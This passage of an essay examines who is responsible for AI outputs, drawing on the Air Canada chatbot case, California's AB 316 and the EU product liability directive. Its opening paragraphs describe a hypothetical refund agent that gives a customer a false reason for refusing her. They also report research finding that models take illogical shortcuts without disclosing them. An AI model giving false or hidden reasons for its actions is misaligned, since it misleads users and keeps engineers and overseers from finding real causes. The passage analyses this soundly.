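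An answer can still be the system's own action when its explanation leaves something out. Suppose the refund agent refuses a refund because of a fraud flag but tells the customer that her claim was late. The flag may still have worked through a state that represents fraud, in which case the refusal is the agent's action, though the stated reason is false. People also give false reasons for what they do, and we still treat the actions as theirs. The omission matters to engineers because they can't use the stated reason to find the real one.

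It is harder to tell whether a model is aware that its explanation is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected answers in which models had taken plainly illogical shortcuts without saying so. It then asked each model, in a new conversation, to judge the steps of its own reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found an illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one. DeepSeek V3 found one in one in three such answers, and Qwen 72B in three in ten. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of making such errors.

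These results don't show that Claude knew about the shortcut while taking it. Claude also found fault with 40 of the other 56 answers in its set, so catching all 13 is weaker evidence than it seems. And any careful reader given the same text could do what a model does when it spots a mistake in a new conversation. To show that Claude knew at the time, researchers would need to find an internal state that represented the error as Claude took the shortcut, and show that changing this state changed what Claude wrote next.

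## Who answers for an output with no traceable cause?

The engineers may never find out what caused the kettle refusal, and asking the refund agent whether it meant to refuse would tell them little. The customer still has a cracked kettle, and the retailer may owe her a refund whatever the cause. Assigning blame is harder, because it may seem unfair to blame anyone for an output that nobody could predict or explain.

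### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) gave the best-known version of this worry in *The responsibility gap*. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator answers for what it does. Matthias argued that this doesn't work for machines that learn, because their behaviour depends on what they have learned, and the manufacturer and operator can't predict it, even in principle. He concluded that neither can be held morally responsible or liable for it. In his view, society could either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

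The machine itself can't fill the gap if Keshet is right that moral responsibility requires an agent that can stand behind what it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as arguing that the less people can control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

The usual reply is that people are responsible for the decision to use an unpredictable machine. The retailer knew it couldn't foresee every answer when it gave the agent permission to pay out or withhold other people's money. It authorized the agent to act on its behalf, so it took on responsibility before the agent handled any requests.

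This reply works well for random draws. If the retailer receives 10,000 requests like the kettle one, and the agent refuses each with a probability of 26.9%, anyone who knows that probability can expect about 2,690 refusals, give or take 90, even though nobody can predict which customers will be refused. The retailer can't call those refusals unforeseeable just because it didn't know which customers they would affect.

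Learned behaviour that nobody suspected is a harder case. Suppose the agent had learned to refuse customers whose order numbers end in 7, and careful testing before release had missed it. The retailer is responsible for taking the risk that something would go wrong. But it would be unfair to blame the retailer as severely as if it had known about the rule, so Matthias is right that there may be less blame to assign than the harm seems to call for.

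But Matthias moves too quickly from blame to liability. Someone who takes a reasonable risk for her own benefit can owe money to the people it harms, even if she did nothing wrong. Compensation doesn't provide an explanation, though. Philosophers have since distinguished cases where no one is to blame from cases where no one can explain what happened, and a customer who gets her £23 back may still want to know why the agent refused.

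### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The same reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

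Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline argued it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. In effect, he wrote, this made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". Some later accounts attribute the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument.

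Rivers rejected the argument, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He then had to decide whether Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

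Rivers found all five without examining how the chatbot had produced its answer. Air Canada had told him nothing about what kind of system it was, so he couldn't have known whether it sampled its words at random or followed a script. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The case is a clear example of assigning responsibility without deciding whether an output was an action. But it is a modest precedent, because a small-claims tribunal decided it and an employee, not a lawyer, represented the airline. Rivers also didn't say how much care would have been enough. If a company's chatbot had answered correctly in 9,999 of 10,000 tests, the company could argue that it had been careful, and a customer who then received a wrong answer would have a weaker claim than Moffatt's.

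Barry Sookman's legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision in that case as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for pre-programmed tools. Future cases may have to deal more directly with rare random errors, which pre-programmed tools don't necessarily make.

### California rules out one defence

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers found remarkable. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

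AI systems can still have autonomy under this section, which defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". But a California court wouldn't need to decide whether the refund refusal was the agent's own action, because the retailer couldn't use that as a defence.

The bill was a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which such a defence had succeeded, though it cited Air Canada as an example of a company that had tried it.

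Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault.

Foreseeability brings back part of Matthias's responsibility gap. The retailer can't argue that the agent decided by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have expected the decision. That argument would be weak if the agent drew from known probabilities and stronger if it followed a hidden rule involving order numbers.

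### Liability without fault in Europe

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), even a careful manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of harm from a defective product. Software counts as a product, and a company that puts its own name on a product counts as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

The explanatory recitals in the Council of the European Union's text (2024) answer Matthias almost directly. They state that a company that designs a product to be capable of developing unexpected behavior should still have to pay for any harm that results.

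Suppose AI software controls when a smart kettle stops heating. The kettle fails to stop, and the boiling water scalds a child. The software works correctly when the manufacturer runs it again. The family would normally have to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the directive requires courts to presume one or both in several situations.

| What the court finds | What it must presume |
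|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

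The manufacturer can challenge any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

Missing records can therefore count against the manufacturer. According to the recitals, the second row includes products that can't log their own operation when the law requires them to. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Nobody has to explain why that bottle exploded, and a court might treat the kettle the same way.

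If the malfunction isn't obvious, the family can rely on the last row. They wouldn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes the cause hard to prove. But they would still have to show that a defect was likely, so an inexplicable accident wouldn't be enough by itself. Reports of the same failure from other owners would help.

The manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though individual countries may remove it. A defect can be discoverable even if no engineer ever finds out what causes it. If the software fails once in 1,000 uses, for example, 3,000 independent tests have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure.

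The directive doesn't help the customer with the cracked kettle, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not a refused refund. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover money lost by users' AI agents either, and reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its own agent causes. The customer would have to rely on her contract with the retailer, which the directive doesn't affect.

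### Which countries are ready

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) repeats, was "after 9 December 2026". Under that wording, neither the old rules nor the new ones would have covered a product launched on 9 December, since the old directive covers only products from before that date. The EU corrected it to "after 8 December" in May 2026.

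Member states also had until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

The count seems slightly older than its date, because Germany had published its new law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order third parties, as well as the defendant, to produce evidence. If a manufacturer had built its kettle software on another company's language model, the family might obtain records from that company too.

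*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a country passes its law, people there generally can't use the new presumptions against a private company.

The national laws also differ on how difficult proof must be, which matters when an output is inexplicable. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so a claimant there only needs to show that proof is difficult.

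The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens wanted to revive the proposal. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

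### Calling it a choice or calling it noise

There is some reason to worry that a company will try to avoid blame by describing an output as its AI system's own choice, but this argument has fared poorly in court. Autonomy can also be a reason to hold a company liable. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A company can also leave losses with its clients without claiming anything about whether its AI is an agent, as JPMorgan's terms show.

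A company's statement that "the AI decided" may do more harm outside court, where a customer may not know that it makes no difference to her claim.

Calling an output "noise" can be just as convenient. Suppose the retailer treats every disputed refusal as a glitch and runs the request again. Only 7.2% of customers would then get two refusals in a row, so most complaints would stop. Customers who didn't complain would still face the original 26.9% refusal rate, and nobody would have asked why the network gives refusals that probability.

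Treating each case as bad luck can also hide unfairness. Suppose the agent refuses 20% of requests in fluent English and 35% of otherwise identical requests with grammatical mistakes. With 20 customers in each group, that might mean four refusals in one group and seven in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With 500 in each group, it would mean about 100 and 175, which chance would almost never produce. The random draw may explain why one customer was refused and another wasn't, but the gap between the groups comes from the network, and the engineers could correct it.

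Random error now looks like the more useful of the two excuses for a company. In California, the retailer can't defend itself by saying the agent chose to refuse, but it can still argue that a refusal was an unforeseeable fluke. A record of similar refusals would weaken that argument, so the retailer has a reason not to look for a pattern.

A retailer that attributes a refusal to random noise should therefore have to say how often such refusals happen and show that they don't depend on who is asking. If it can do both, it knew the odds when it left the agent in charge of refunds, so it should refund the customer for the kettle.
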